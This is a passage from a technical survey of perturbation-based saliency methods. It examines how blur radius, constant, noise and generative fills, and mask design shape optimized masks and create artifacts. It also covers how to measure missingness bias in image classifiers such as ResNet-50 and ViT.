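With blending, the slope at a pixel is proportional to the difference between the pixel and its blurred value, by the same rule as for a constant colour. This difference, the residual, is close to zero wherever the picture is smooth. It is zero on an evenly lit wall, and also in a sky that brightens steadily towards the horizon, because the brighter pixels on one side balance the darker ones on the other. The Laplacian is zero in both cases too, so variable-radius blur also gives zero slope there.

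Where a plain object with brightness 180 meets a background of 80 along a straight edge, a blur with σ = 10 darkens the object by about 31 levels at 5 pixels from the edge, 16 at 10 pixels and 2 at 20 pixels. If the object is 100 pixels across, the blur leaves its middle unchanged. The optimizer can therefore affect the score only by changing the mask in a band along the outline, and the finished mask tends to show a rim even if the classifier depends on the object's colour. Doubling σ doubles the width of the band.

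*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that a blurred baseline for integrated gradients favours high-frequency information, so pixels that resemble their neighbours may receive too little importance. Blurring barely changes smooth areas of any colour, whereas a constant fill leaves only areas of its own colour unchanged. Blur may therefore hide almost none of the evidence a classifier needs to tell a black cat from a grey one, or healthy skin from reddened skin.

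The small residual also has an advantage, because it leaves an optimizer almost no way to draw faint stripes across a sky. This helps explain why blur produces fewer artifacts than the other fills. Blur protects less against artifacts in grass, fur or foliage, where the residual is large.

### Too little blur and too much

If σ is too small, the classifier still recognizes the object when the whole picture is blurred. A preservation mask can then be nearly empty, because the fill alone keeps the score high. With a deletion mask, blurring the object does not lower the score enough. If the optimization has to reach a set score, the mask must cover more of the picture or create an artifact that lowers the score more than blurring alone does.

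If σ is very large, the fill approaches the photograph's average colour, which brings back the flat patches and visible borders of constant fills. According to *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022), a slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes hardly any information, while a wider blur removes more but is more likely to create artifacts. Picard and colleagues did not test Gaussian blur, but they measured a similar trade-off for eleven other fills. The fills that removed more information, judged by the fall in the logits, also moved the network's internal response further from its responses to training images.

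A blur can turn noise into an almost constant colour. Tokas and colleagues use Gaussian noise blurred at σ = 20 as one of their fills. Each blurred value averages the equivalent of about 5,000 independent draws, which reduces the spread of the noise by a factor of about 70.

### The full-blur check

One can find the lower limit for σ before making any mask, by blurring the whole image and measuring the classifier's score for the class under study, then raising σ until the score stops falling. The smallest σ at which the score is near its minimum removes most of what blur can remove, without bringing the image closer to a flat colour than necessary.

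Other methods have similar requirements. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduces I-GOS, a mask optimizer that follows integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones. I-GOS needs a baseline image for which the classifier has very little confidence in the class, so it uses a grey or highly blurred image. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), which accumulates gradients while an image gradually blurs, recommends a maximum blur strong enough to leave the image "information-less". Its blur parameter is the variance of the Gaussian, so a value of 100 corresponds to σ = 10.

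Suppose the classifier gives the robin photograph a probability of 0.92 for robin. The numbers below are invented and assume an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| σ for the whole image | Probability of robin |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.02 |

A radius of σ = 20 is a reasonable choice here, since raising it to 30 lowers the probability by only another 0.01. Blurring the whole image lowers the probability by 0.21 at σ = 5 and by 0.89 at σ = 20. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the smaller drop offsets the penalty for hiding at most 2,100 of the 50,176 pixels, and the larger drop offsets the penalty for 8,900. Changing the radius without changing the penalty weight therefore changes how large a mask can get before its penalty outweighs the drop in probability.

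The same two measurements give a scale for the scores of later composites. If p is the score of a composite, p₀ that of the original and p_b that of the fully blurred image, the normalized score is

$$s=\frac{p-p_b}{p_0-p_b}$$

The normalized score is 1 for the original picture and 0 for the fully blurred one. Fong and Vedaldi also normalize by the scores of these two pictures, but their printed formula has p − p₀ in the numerator, so it ranges from 0 for the original to −1 for full blur. Adding 1 to their formula gives the version above.

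If a deletion mask at σ = 20 produces a composite with a probability of 0.12, the normalized score is 0.09 divided by 0.89, or about 0.10. This means the mask has removed about 90% of the score that blurring the whole picture would remove. In one example from Fong and colleagues, blurring the best 20% of the image had about the same effect as blurring all of it.

Normalized scores below 0 or above 1 are worth checking. If the composite with a probability of 0.12 had come from a run at σ = 10, where full blur gives 0.30, its normalized score would be about −0.29, meaning that hiding part of the picture lowered the probability more than hiding all of it. An artifact could cause this, but so could sharp background that supports a competing class. Values above 1 also occur. In the same example from Fong and colleagues, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the untouched photograph.

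The check does not work for every image. If the score never falls much, the class probably depends on colour or layout, and another fill is needed. If the score falls and then rises again, the classifier may associate the class with blurred pictures. In both cases p₀ − p_b may be small, and dividing by it magnifies meaningless differences. It also helps to record which class scores highest on the fully blurred image, because a confident wrong answer there means the blur itself is adding evidence.

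### Published radii and what they can be compared with

Most published radii lie between 10 and 20 pixels, but they come from different operators and tasks. Brocki and Chung blurred ImageNet validation images at several radii and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel inputs. They chose σ = 14, requiring accuracy to drop to zero on fully blurred images. Accuracy measures only whether the correct class ranks first, so the probability of that class can still be above its minimum for a particular photograph.

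The blur also depends on the software. PyTorch's *gaussian_blur* takes σ and the size of the kernel (the grid of weights) separately, and a kernel that is too small cuts off most of the Gaussian. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) lists a blurred baseline with σ = 20 and a kernel of 25 by 25 pixels, which reaches only 12 pixels from its centre. The remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 7 pixels, so the blur is roughly a third as wide as its stated radius. PIL, a common Python imaging library, takes a single number, the radius, and approximates the Gaussian by applying a simpler average repeatedly and rounding after each pass, as *Privacy Blur* (2025) describes.

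| Source | Stated σ | Period that keeps half its contrast | Use of the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 10 | 53 pixels | mask optimization, variable radius |
| Facebook (TorchRay) | 20 | 107 pixels | mask optimization, variable radius |
| Brocki and Chung | 14 | 75 pixels | testing finished saliency maps |
| Tokas and colleagues | 20 | 107 pixels | hiding a fixed region |
| *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* | 20 | 107 pixels | baseline for integrated gradients |
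| *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* | 20, with a 25-pixel kernel | about 40 pixels | baseline for integrated gradients |

The blurs also differ in how they treat the image's edges. Fong and colleagues' formula divides by the weights that fall inside the image, so a flat area stays flat up to the edge. PyTorch's function reflects the image at its borders. By default, the blur function in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.utils* treats everything outside the image as zero and does not correct for it. This pulls a blurred pixel at the edge about halfway to zero, and at σ = 20 it pulls a pixel 20 pixels further in about 16% of the way. A smooth sky along the top of the image therefore has a residual in TorchRay, and the optimizer can change the score by hiding the sky.

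As of 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that reruns a mask optimizer at several blur radii and compares the masks. The article on attribution baselines calls its radius of 20 somewhat arbitrary and leaves a comparison across radii to others. The full-blur check can rule out a radius that is too small, but it cannot show whether the mask would stay in the same place at a larger one. Testing this requires more runs on the same image, for example at 15 and 30 pixels if the check suggested 20, with the mask area fixed so that the penalty weight does not affect the comparison.

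## How the optimized mask changes when the fill changes

Researchers have compared masks across kinds of fill more often than across blur radii. The main comparisons, from 2017 and 2018, used classifiers and image generators that are long out of date, so their scores are of only historical interest. But many of the failures they found follow from the arithmetic of blending, which has not changed.

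### Shapes in the sky and swirls on a cup

Fong and Vedaldi published two failed deletion masks for GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier from the mid-2010s. One was optimized with a constant fill on a photograph of a pole against the sky. It left the pole uncovered and added sharp shapes to the sky, and GoogLeNet no longer recognized the picture. The size and smoothness penalties had the same weights as for the paper's ordinary blur masks, so unusually weak penalties cannot explain the result.

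For the second photograph, of a cup, the optimizer applied the constant, noise and blur fills jointly, so the mask had to work with all three. The mask still developed structured swirls along the cup's rim. Both penalties had only a tenth of their usual weight in this run, so the example does not show whether the swirls would appear under normal penalties. It does show that combining fills does not prevent them by itself. All three fills share the same mask, so a swirl in the mask leaves a swirl-shaped boundary in every composite.

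The two photographs fit Fong and Vedaldi's view that blur causes fewer artifacts because it creates fewer sharp colour contrasts. Blur barely changes a smooth sky, so the optimizer can draw there only with another fill, but even blur changes the strong edge of a cup's rim.

These patterns can be too faint for a person to notice. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* shows a photograph of a tabby cat multiplied by an adversarial mask, one made to mislead the classifier. The result looks almost unchanged, but the classifier no longer labels it a tabby cat.

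Fong and Vedaldi's remedies act on the mask rather than the fill. At each step, they shift the mask randomly by up to three pixels relative to the image, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment is no longer effective. They also use the coarse mask and the smoothness penalty.

The same paper also tests a change of fill in occlusion, which covers patches at fixed positions and involves no mask optimization. It scores the results with the pointing game, in which a saliency map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, standard occlusion scored 44.50% and occlusion with soft-edged blurred circles scored 45.41%. The patch's shape and border changed along with the fill, so the 0.91-point gain cannot be attributed to blur alone. Another version varied the size of the blurred circles and chose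 the smallest of the most effective ones. It scored 42.31%, so the way the circles were chosen affected the score more than the switch from standard patches to blurred circles did.

### One search with six fills

Chang and colleagues ran a much fuller comparison in 2018. They used their method, FIDO, to explain a ResNet classifier with six different fills, keeping the search and objective the same.

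FIDO was designed to include fills from generative models, which complete a picture from its visible part. Such a model requires each pixel to be either visible or hidden, and a mask value of 0.4 is neither. FIDO therefore gives each pixel u a probability θ(u) of staying visible and draws on/off masks from these probabilities. The generative model can then fill in the pixels hidden by each mask.

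Every probability starts at 0.5. At each of 300 steps, FIDO draws a batch of masks, makes a fill for each, runs the classifier on the composites and averages the loss. For the preservation objective, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathrm{Bern}(\theta)}\bigl[-s_c(\Phi(x,m))+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1\bigr]$$

where s_c is the log-odds of class c, and Bern(θ) means that each pixel stays visible with its own probability, independently of the others. An on/off draw has no slope, so FIDO computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the draw and uses them to update the probabilities. The final probabilities are the saliency map. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps, probably because the gradient estimates were too noisy.

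The formulas printed in the FIDO paper are inconsistent about which mask value keeps a pixel, which matters to anyone implementing the method from them. In the formula for the composite, 1 means keeping the pixel, but in the size penalties, 1 means replacing it. The formula above uses 1 for keeping throughout.

On/off masks make some artifacts harder to produce. A soft mask can create faint stripes by alternating between 1 and 0.9, whereas each pixel in a FIDO composite is essentially either original or replaced. While the probabilities are near 0.5, which pixels are hidden also changes with every draw, so the result of the search cannot depend on an exact pattern. This protection weakens as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, because the draws become nearly identical.

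Three of the six fills are independent of the mask: the dataset mean, a copy of the image blurred at σ = 10, and random colour with Gaussian noise. The other three depend on what remains visible. The local average is the mean of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window. The variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to complete images, tends to produce smooth fills. The generative adversarial network (GAN) produces texture that matches the surroundings.

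The table gives results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and includes three reference boxes that don't use a mask. Lower is better in both columns.

| Fill or reference box | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
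| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Central box covering half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Box drawn by a person | 0.0% | 0.392 |

### Why the GAN fill comes last on one metric and first on the other

Both metrics use the smallest box that contains all pixels with a saliency above 0.5. Localization error compares this box with one that a person drew around the object, and counts an error if the area the two boxes share is at most half of the area they cover together.

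The Saliency Metric, which comes from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, uses no human box. It cuts out the smallest box, enlarges it to the classifier's input size and measures the probability p of the class. If a is the box's share of the image, the metric is

$$\log\max(a,\,0.05)-\log p$$

so it rewards a small box that the classifier still recognizes.

Suppose a person draws a box around the robin that covers 40% of the photograph, and a mask marks only the head, whose box lies inside the person's box and covers 8%. The overlap is 8 divided by 40, or 0.2, so the mask fails the localization test. If the classifier gives the enlarged head a probability of 0.80, the Saliency Metric, where lower is better, is log(0.08/0.80), or about −2.3. A mask that marks the whole bird passes the localization test, but with a probability of 0.92 its Saliency Metric is only about −0.8.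 The GAN fill gave compact masks like the one of the head, which explains why the two measures give opposite rankings. Even the boxes drawn by people, which have no localization error by definition, do worse on the Saliency Metric than the GAN masks.

Localization error measures how well the mask outlines the object, which a correct explanation need not do if, for example, the classifier recognizes an animal by its head. The Saliency Metric is closer to the preservation objective. It scores the classifier on a crop of the original image, without the fill, so an artifact that works only in the masked composite doesn't improve the score. But a small crop that has been enlarged and stretched is also an unusual input.

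One stray speck can make both scores much worse, because the box has to include it. If the mask correctly marks the robin's head but also marks a speck in the far corner, the box may cover most of the photograph. This may be why the dataset mean's score of 0.836 is so close to the whole image's 1.029.

On the Saliency Metric, five of the six fills did worse than a reference box placed in the centre of every picture without using the classifier or the picture's content. On localization, only the local average beat that box, by 0.2 points. The table is good evidence that the fill changes the mask, since the search, objective and classifier stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence about which mask is right.

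All six fills also used the same penalty weight. A preservation mask can shrink further when the fill by itself keeps more of the class score, so some of the difference in mask size may reflect the balance between score and penalty.

### What a compact mask from a generative fill can mean

Kolek and colleagues give a reason not to prefer a generative fill just because its masks are small. A region left out of the mask may be unimportant, or it may be easy for the GAN to repaint from the context. In their example, a GAN paints in a car whenever the context includes a traffic light, so the mask could leave out the car even if the classification depends on it.

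When Chang and colleagues hid randomly chosen pixels in 1,000 images, ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability with the VAE and GAN fills than with the other four. These two fills evidently restored information about the object, or at least disturbed the classifier less.

The Saliency Metric addresses part of the objection because its crop contains no GAN-generated pixels. A good score means that the classifier recognizes the selected area together with whatever else lies within its box. The score doesn't measure the importance of the area outside the box. Repainting is a larger problem for a deletion mask, because a GAN that restores the hidden object keeps the classifier's score high and forces the mask to cover more.

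In another test, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in 1,533 images with GAN output, in order of saliency. Masks made with the VAE and GAN fills needed fewer replacements to lower the score by a given amount. The test favours masks made with the same GAN, as they acknowledge, but masks made with the local average and the VAE also needed fewer replacements than those made with the mean, blur and random colour.

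### Patches, lines and the need for smoothing

The type of artifact also depended on the fill. Chang and colleagues compared Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask under two fills while increasing the size penalty from 0.0005 to 0.005. Blur left small patches and isolated pixels away from the object, while random colour left lines. Both fills produced more artifacts when the penalty was weak, as did FIDO with the GAN. The continuous mask needed a penalty about five times as large as FIDO's to produce similar-looking masks, so comparing the two methods at equal penalties puts the continuous mask at a disadvantage.

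Avoiding artifacts required a coarser mask with the dataset-mean fill than with the GAN fill. Masks optimized with the GAN fill still had some small marks outside the object. A stronger smoothness penalty removed more of these marks, but a very strong one also erased parts of the mask that seemed to belong.

Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation, especially when the fill was the dataset mean. They suspect that deletion is easier to satisfy. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an optimizer can lower the probability of one class by raising any of the 999 others, whereas preservation requires a pattern that supports one particular class. All their later experiments, including those in the table, used preservation, so the gaps between the fills could differ under deletion.

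They measured artifacts by the share of the mask outside the human-annotated box, which was lowest for the GAN. But a classifier can use real evidence from outside the object. In one of their examples, the mask marks a net around a fish, and they consider the net relevant context. Their measure would still count any part of the net outside the box as an artifact.

A mask's smoothness can matter as much as the fill. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) uses a "hallucination score" to measure artificial edges in masks for a ResNet18 classifier. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint scored extremely high, while Fong and colleagues' smooth masks scored close to zero. The unconstrained masks also scored best on one of the paper's measures of explanation quality, so choosing masks by that measure alone would have favored those with the most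 artificial edges.

A stricter limit on the mask's shape removes such patterns altogether. *Weakly Supervised Virus Capsid Detection with Image-Level Annotations in Electron Microscopy Images* (Kniesel, Sick and colleagues, 2025) optimizes only the position of a round Gaussian mask, whose width shrinks on a fixed schedule. Because the search changes only the mask's two coordinates, it cannot produce lines or specks with any fill. However, the user has to know the object's size and shape in advance, which is realistic for virus particles but not for most photographs.

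### A GAN fill in a continuous mask

FIDO introduced both on/off masks and generative fills. To separate their effects, Chang and colleagues combined the GAN fill with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask. They first had to choose a threshold for which partly hidden pixels to treat as visible when running the GAN. The table gives the results on 1,000 images.

| Search and fill | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
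|---|---|---|
| Continuous mask, blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Continuous mask, random colour | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, threshold 0.1 | 90.2% | 1.426 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, threshold 0.3 | 79.1% | 0.535 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, threshold 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.595 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, threshold 0.5 | 63.1% | 1.103 |
| FIDO, blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| FIDO, random colour | 53.3% | 0.784 |
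| FIDO, GAN | 52.1% | −0.092 |

The continuous mask with a GAN is highly sensitive to the threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 doubles the Saliency Metric, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.1 nearly triples it. Anyone who added a modern image generator to a soft-mask optimizer would also have to choose a threshold, and a poor one could give a worse mask than plain blur.

With blur as the fill, switching from the continuous mask to FIDO improved the Saliency Metric by 0.33, and then switching the fill from blur to the GAN improved it by another 0.86. Within FIDO, blur scored slightly better than random colour on both metrics on these 1,000 images, but slightly worse on both in the full validation set.

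### Changing the fill during the run

An optimizer can draw a new fill at each step instead of using the same one throughout. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* does this with blur and noisy random colours while training its masking network. A mask that works only with a grey fill then fails whenever the fill is blue or a blurred copy of the image.

Averaging over fills can also weaken faint patterns created by the mask. Suppose a patch of sky has brightness 0.80, and the mask alternates between 1 and 0.9 to make stripes. A black fill darkens every second stripe by 0.08, and a white fill brightens it by 0.02. If the classifier responds roughly linearly to such faint stripes, their average effect is the same as darkening by 0.03, which is less than half the effect of the black fill alone. If the sky has brightness 0.50, the two effects cancel.

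This cancellation also hides real evidence. Near a mask value of 1, a pixel with a brightness of 0.50 gets equal and opposite slopes from the black and white fills, so their average is close to zero. Averaging the two fills can therefore miss evidence in mid-grey pixels, as a mid-grey fill would, although neither fill has this problem alone. The problem is smaller when a run starts with a partly hidden image, because the classifier's gradients can then differ between the two fills, so the slopes need not cancel.

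Random fills cannot remove anything that all the fills share. For example, the mask's boundary stays in the same place whatever colour fills it, as the swirls on the cup's rim illustrate.

The paper warns that adversarial artifacts may still occur, and adds a smoothness penalty and a coarser mask. Its masking network provides further protection because it learns from 250,000 images and so has difficulty storing a separate misleading pattern for each one. A mask optimized for a single photograph lacks this protection, and the paper describes such masks as overfitting to the image.

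### Fill choices in 2025 and 2026

As of 2026, no later comparison appears to match FIDO's in scale, but newer work adds evidence that the right fill depends on the model. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) optimize one mask for both preservation and deletion. For ResNet-101, they average the objective over black, white and dataset-mean fills. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they use only a blurred copy, because the model often seemed to interpret uniform backgrounds as particular classes. They also use a different size penalty and class score for each model, so differences between the ResNet and ViT masks could come from the fill, those other settings or the models themselves.

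Trędowicz and colleagues randomize more of the composite. At each step they build four composites, each with a newly distorted copy of the photograph and a blur radius drawn between 15 and 25 pixels. They then crop, rotate and recolour the composites at random, partly to stop the mask from exploiting low-frequency artifacts from the blur. They still say that the masks depend on how the composite is made, and that a selected region is sufficient only with that composite.

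They also measured how much masks vary when only the random seed changes. For class probabilities, masks from different seeds had an average overlap of about 0.6, calculated as shared area divided by combined area after thresholding at 0.5. If two fills give masks with an overlap of 0.6, the difference may be no larger than the variation between seeds, so a comparison of fills needs several seeds for each.

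In models that answer in words, the fill can also influence which part of the answer the mask explains. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) compare the probability of each word or word fragment given the original image with its probability given a fully blurred one. They build the score from the words and fragments whose probability falls most, then optimize a mask with the same blurred image as the fill. A word that the model can still infer from the blurred colours may therefore be left out of the score before the optimization starts.

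Blurring an image can also change a model's answer. In one example, blurring a painting changes the artist named by the model LLaVA-1.5 from Leonardo da Vinci to Vincent van Gogh. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images, full blur lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's original answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. The model may have produced those answers from the question alone, or the blur may have left enough information in the image. Testing a second fill, such as flat grey, would help distinguish these explanations.

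### Signs that the fill has shaped the mask

The table lists visible signs that the fill has influenced the mask. Each sign can also have a cause unrelated to the fill, so readers have to compare the mask with the photograph.

| What the mask looks like | How the fill can cause it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines or curls in a plain area, with the object left alone | a constant or noise fill supplies contrast to draw with | a wire, branch or crack in the photograph |
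| Small patches scattered away from the object | blur changes textured background in a way that affects the score | real background evidence, such as a fishing net |
| Long lines away from the object | a random colour creates new edges | a real edge that the classifier uses |
| Speckle that moves when the noise is redrawn | the mask selects pixels where one noise sample happens to help | a smoothness penalty that is too weak |
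| A rim around the object with an empty middle | blur barely changes a smooth interior, or a constant fill matches its colour | a classifier that relies on the outline |
| A preservation mask that keeps the surroundings and omits the object | the fill supplies the object's colour, as black does for a black cat | a classifier that relies on the background |
| An almost empty preservation mask with a high score | a weak blur leaves the object recognizable, or a generative fill repaints it | a small feature that is enough for the classifier |
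| Large areas with intermediate values | variable-radius blur removes texture there at little penalty | an optimization that stopped too early |

Rerunning the optimizer with one change can often distinguish these explanations. If the mask marks the sofa around a black cat when the fill is black, but marks the cat when the fill is white, the black fill was probably supplying the cat's shape. If the mask marks the net around a fish whether the fill is grey, blurred or generated, the classifier is more likely to be using the net as evidence. Applying a finished mask with a new fill, without optimizing it again, is a separate test.

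## Checking whether masked images fall outside the training distribution

Nobody can compute how probable a masked image is under the training distribution of a large image classifier, so researchers look for signs that the fill has misled the classifier. A finished mask gives only indirect signs. A more direct check, which needs no optimizer, is to hide random parts of many photographs and record how the classifier's answers change. If the classifier changes its answer when a patch of distant grass turns black, or labels bird photographs as crossword puzzles, it is probably responding to the fill.

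Jain and colleagues call this error missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how features are blanked out. Their 2022 experiments are still the fullest study of it.

### Black patches and dropped patches

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They masked patches for ResNet-50 by painting them black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they masked patches without a fill by dropping their tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the patches inside the network. Both models were trained with only random crops and flips as augmentation, so their training images had no blanked-out regions.

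The first symptom is a change in how often the model predicts each class. ImageNet's validation classes are equally common, so an accurate classifier predicts all 1,000 about equally often. When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S still predicted the classes almost equally often. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so that prediction is a fair description of the masked image, though not of the original photograph.

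Jain and colleagues also counted how often predictions changed when they hid patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when they hid the least salient patches first, while ViT-S usually kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing.

When a prediction changed, they measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet. This database arranges words in a hierarchy, so robin is close to finch and far from carton. With 25% of the picture black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while ViT-S still predicted related classes. This measure helps because lost information and a misleading fill tend to cause different mistakes. If the mask hides a robin's breast, a model might reasonably predict finch, but a prediction of carton would suggest that the fill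 misled it.

The fill can still cause a wrong label when that label is close to the correct one. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 often labels a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the fill is black, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more masked photographs that ResNet-50 assigns to plausible but wrong classes, while vision transformers label them correctly when the masked tokens are removed.

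The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of hiding patches. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, but more than it did with dropped patches. Both the architecture and dropping patches instead of filling them therefore reduce bias.

### Other fills, shapes and training

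Black is not an unusually bad fill colour. When Jain and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 tests using the dataset mean, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel, the results closely matched those for black.

Blur reduced the bias without removing it. They set σ to 10 but used a kernel of 21 by 21 pixels, which cuts the Gaussian off at one standard deviation and leaves an effective radius of only about 5.6 pixels. They point out that a person can still roughly tell the class of a fully blurred image at that setting. Some of the improvement may therefore come from evidence that the blur left visible, and little can be inferred from the result about a true radius of 20.

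ResNet-18, VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes gave similar results. Using superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour, also gave similar results. The bias was weaker for very large patches.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues removed regions closer to what a practitioner might hide. They took the people out of 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S still listed the same other objects. The ResNet-50's lists changed more, even though a person is a single, fairly compact region.

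Retraining gives the best evidence that predictions flip because masked images are unfamiliar. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, it kept its predictions much more often than the standard one. Black patches remove the same pixels for both models, so lost information alone cannot explain the difference. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S with dropped patches. However, the retrained ResNet-50 is a different model, so explanations of its predictions may not apply to the original.

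### What the bias does to explanations

Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, an explanation method that hides random combinations of regions, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses each region's weight in that model as its importance. They made explanations with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours.

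They measured agreement between two explanations as the number of patches they share divided by the number in either. Two random choices of 20 patches from 196 share about 2, for an agreement of roughly 0.05. ResNet-50's explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones. With dropped patches, ViT-S gives the same explanation for every colour because no colour enters the calculation, so this consistency does not show that the explanation is right.

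A second test hid the patches that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, rankings from its own LIME explanation, a ResNet-50 with another random seed, ViT-S and chance all had almost the same effect. For ViT-S, the ranking from its own explanation changed predictions fastest, while the random ranking and ResNet-50's ranking had little effect. After retraining with black patches, ResNet-50's predictions also changed fastest with the ranking from its own explanation.

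The ResNet-50 result has two possible causes. LIME may have produced poor explanations, or the test may not distinguish good explanations from poor ones, because it hides patches with the same black fill as LIME and almost any set of black patches changes the prediction. The retraining result doesn't show which cause is correct, because retraining changed the model for both LIME and the test.

### A single number for the shift

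Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the change in predicted classes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let q_c be the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to class c, and p_c the share after random masking. The missingness bias is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged, and it grows as predictions move to classes that were rare on clean images.

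Suppose a classifier with two classes predicts robin for half of the clean images and finch for the other half. On masked images it predicts robin 80% of the time and finch 20%. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.376-0.183=0.193$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. When the clean shares are equal, as here, the divergence also equals the logarithm of the number of classes minus the entropy of the masked predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the predictions are spread. In this example, the calculation gives 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, as before. Jain and colleagues plot entropy, so a drop in their curves corresponds to a rise in this divergence.

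The divergence misses errors that cancel out. If a model labeled half the images "robin" and half "finch", and masking swapped every label, the shares would stay at 50% each and the divergence would be zero. The divergence should therefore be reported with a flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes under masking.

Estimating the divergence also takes many images. If the clean shares are treated as exact, chance alone adds roughly (K − 1)/(2N) nats for K classes and N masked images, which is 0.01 for 2 classes and 50 images, and 0.05 for 1,000 classes and 10,000 images. The divergence is infinite if any masked image receives a class that no clean image received, so with small samples it helps to add a small count to every class first.

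Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on brain scans and found that black patches clearly shifted its predictions towards "healthy", even when the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour, were left uncovered. A transformer can therefore still have this bias when the hidden patches are filled.

### Scores from detectors

Class shares and flip rates describe a model's behaviour across many composites. An out-of-distribution detector can score how unfamiliar a single composite is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detectors that use the classifier's outputs, its internal features, or a separate generative model. The generative model either estimates how probable an image is or tries to reconstruct it. No single score works well for both slightly and extremely unusual inputs.

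High confidence does not mean that an input is familiar. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that gave pure noise a confidence of 91%. Their own check, designed for masked images, compares the classifier's internal features for a composite with the weight vector of each class and keeps the highest cosine similarity, h. They then place h on a scale between the same photograph fully covered in grey and the untouched original:

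$$s=\frac{h_{\text{composite}}-h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{grey}}}$$

Results are clipped to the range 0 to 1. If h is 0.62 for the original, 0.22 for full grey and 0.42 for the composite, the score is 0.5. Qiu and colleagues multiply the class probability by this score, so that unfamiliar composites count less in an explanation.

The score does not distinguish an unnatural picture from a natural one that lacks the object. A real photograph of a robin behind a leaf can score low because it may not strongly resemble any class, while an unnatural composite can score 1 if it strongly resembles a crossword puzzle. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect the image more closely, but a high score is only weak evidence that the image is natural.

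Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, compare whole collections with the Fréchet inception distance. They run 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 masked versions of them through InceptionV3, take 2,048 internal features for each image, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each collection. The distance is

$$\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\bigr)$$

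where the primed terms belong to the masked collection. Painting each hidden superpixel in its own average colour gave a distance of 30.5. Two generative fills came out on either side of it, DeepFill at 56.5 and LaMa at 6.7, so generated content is not automatically closer to real photographs than a flat colour is.

A fill that changed nothing would give a distance close to zero, because the masked images would be the same photographs. In one of their examples, LaMa repainted three hidden rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. A low distance is therefore useful only alongside a check that the fill has removed the evidence.

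### Models trained on partly hidden images

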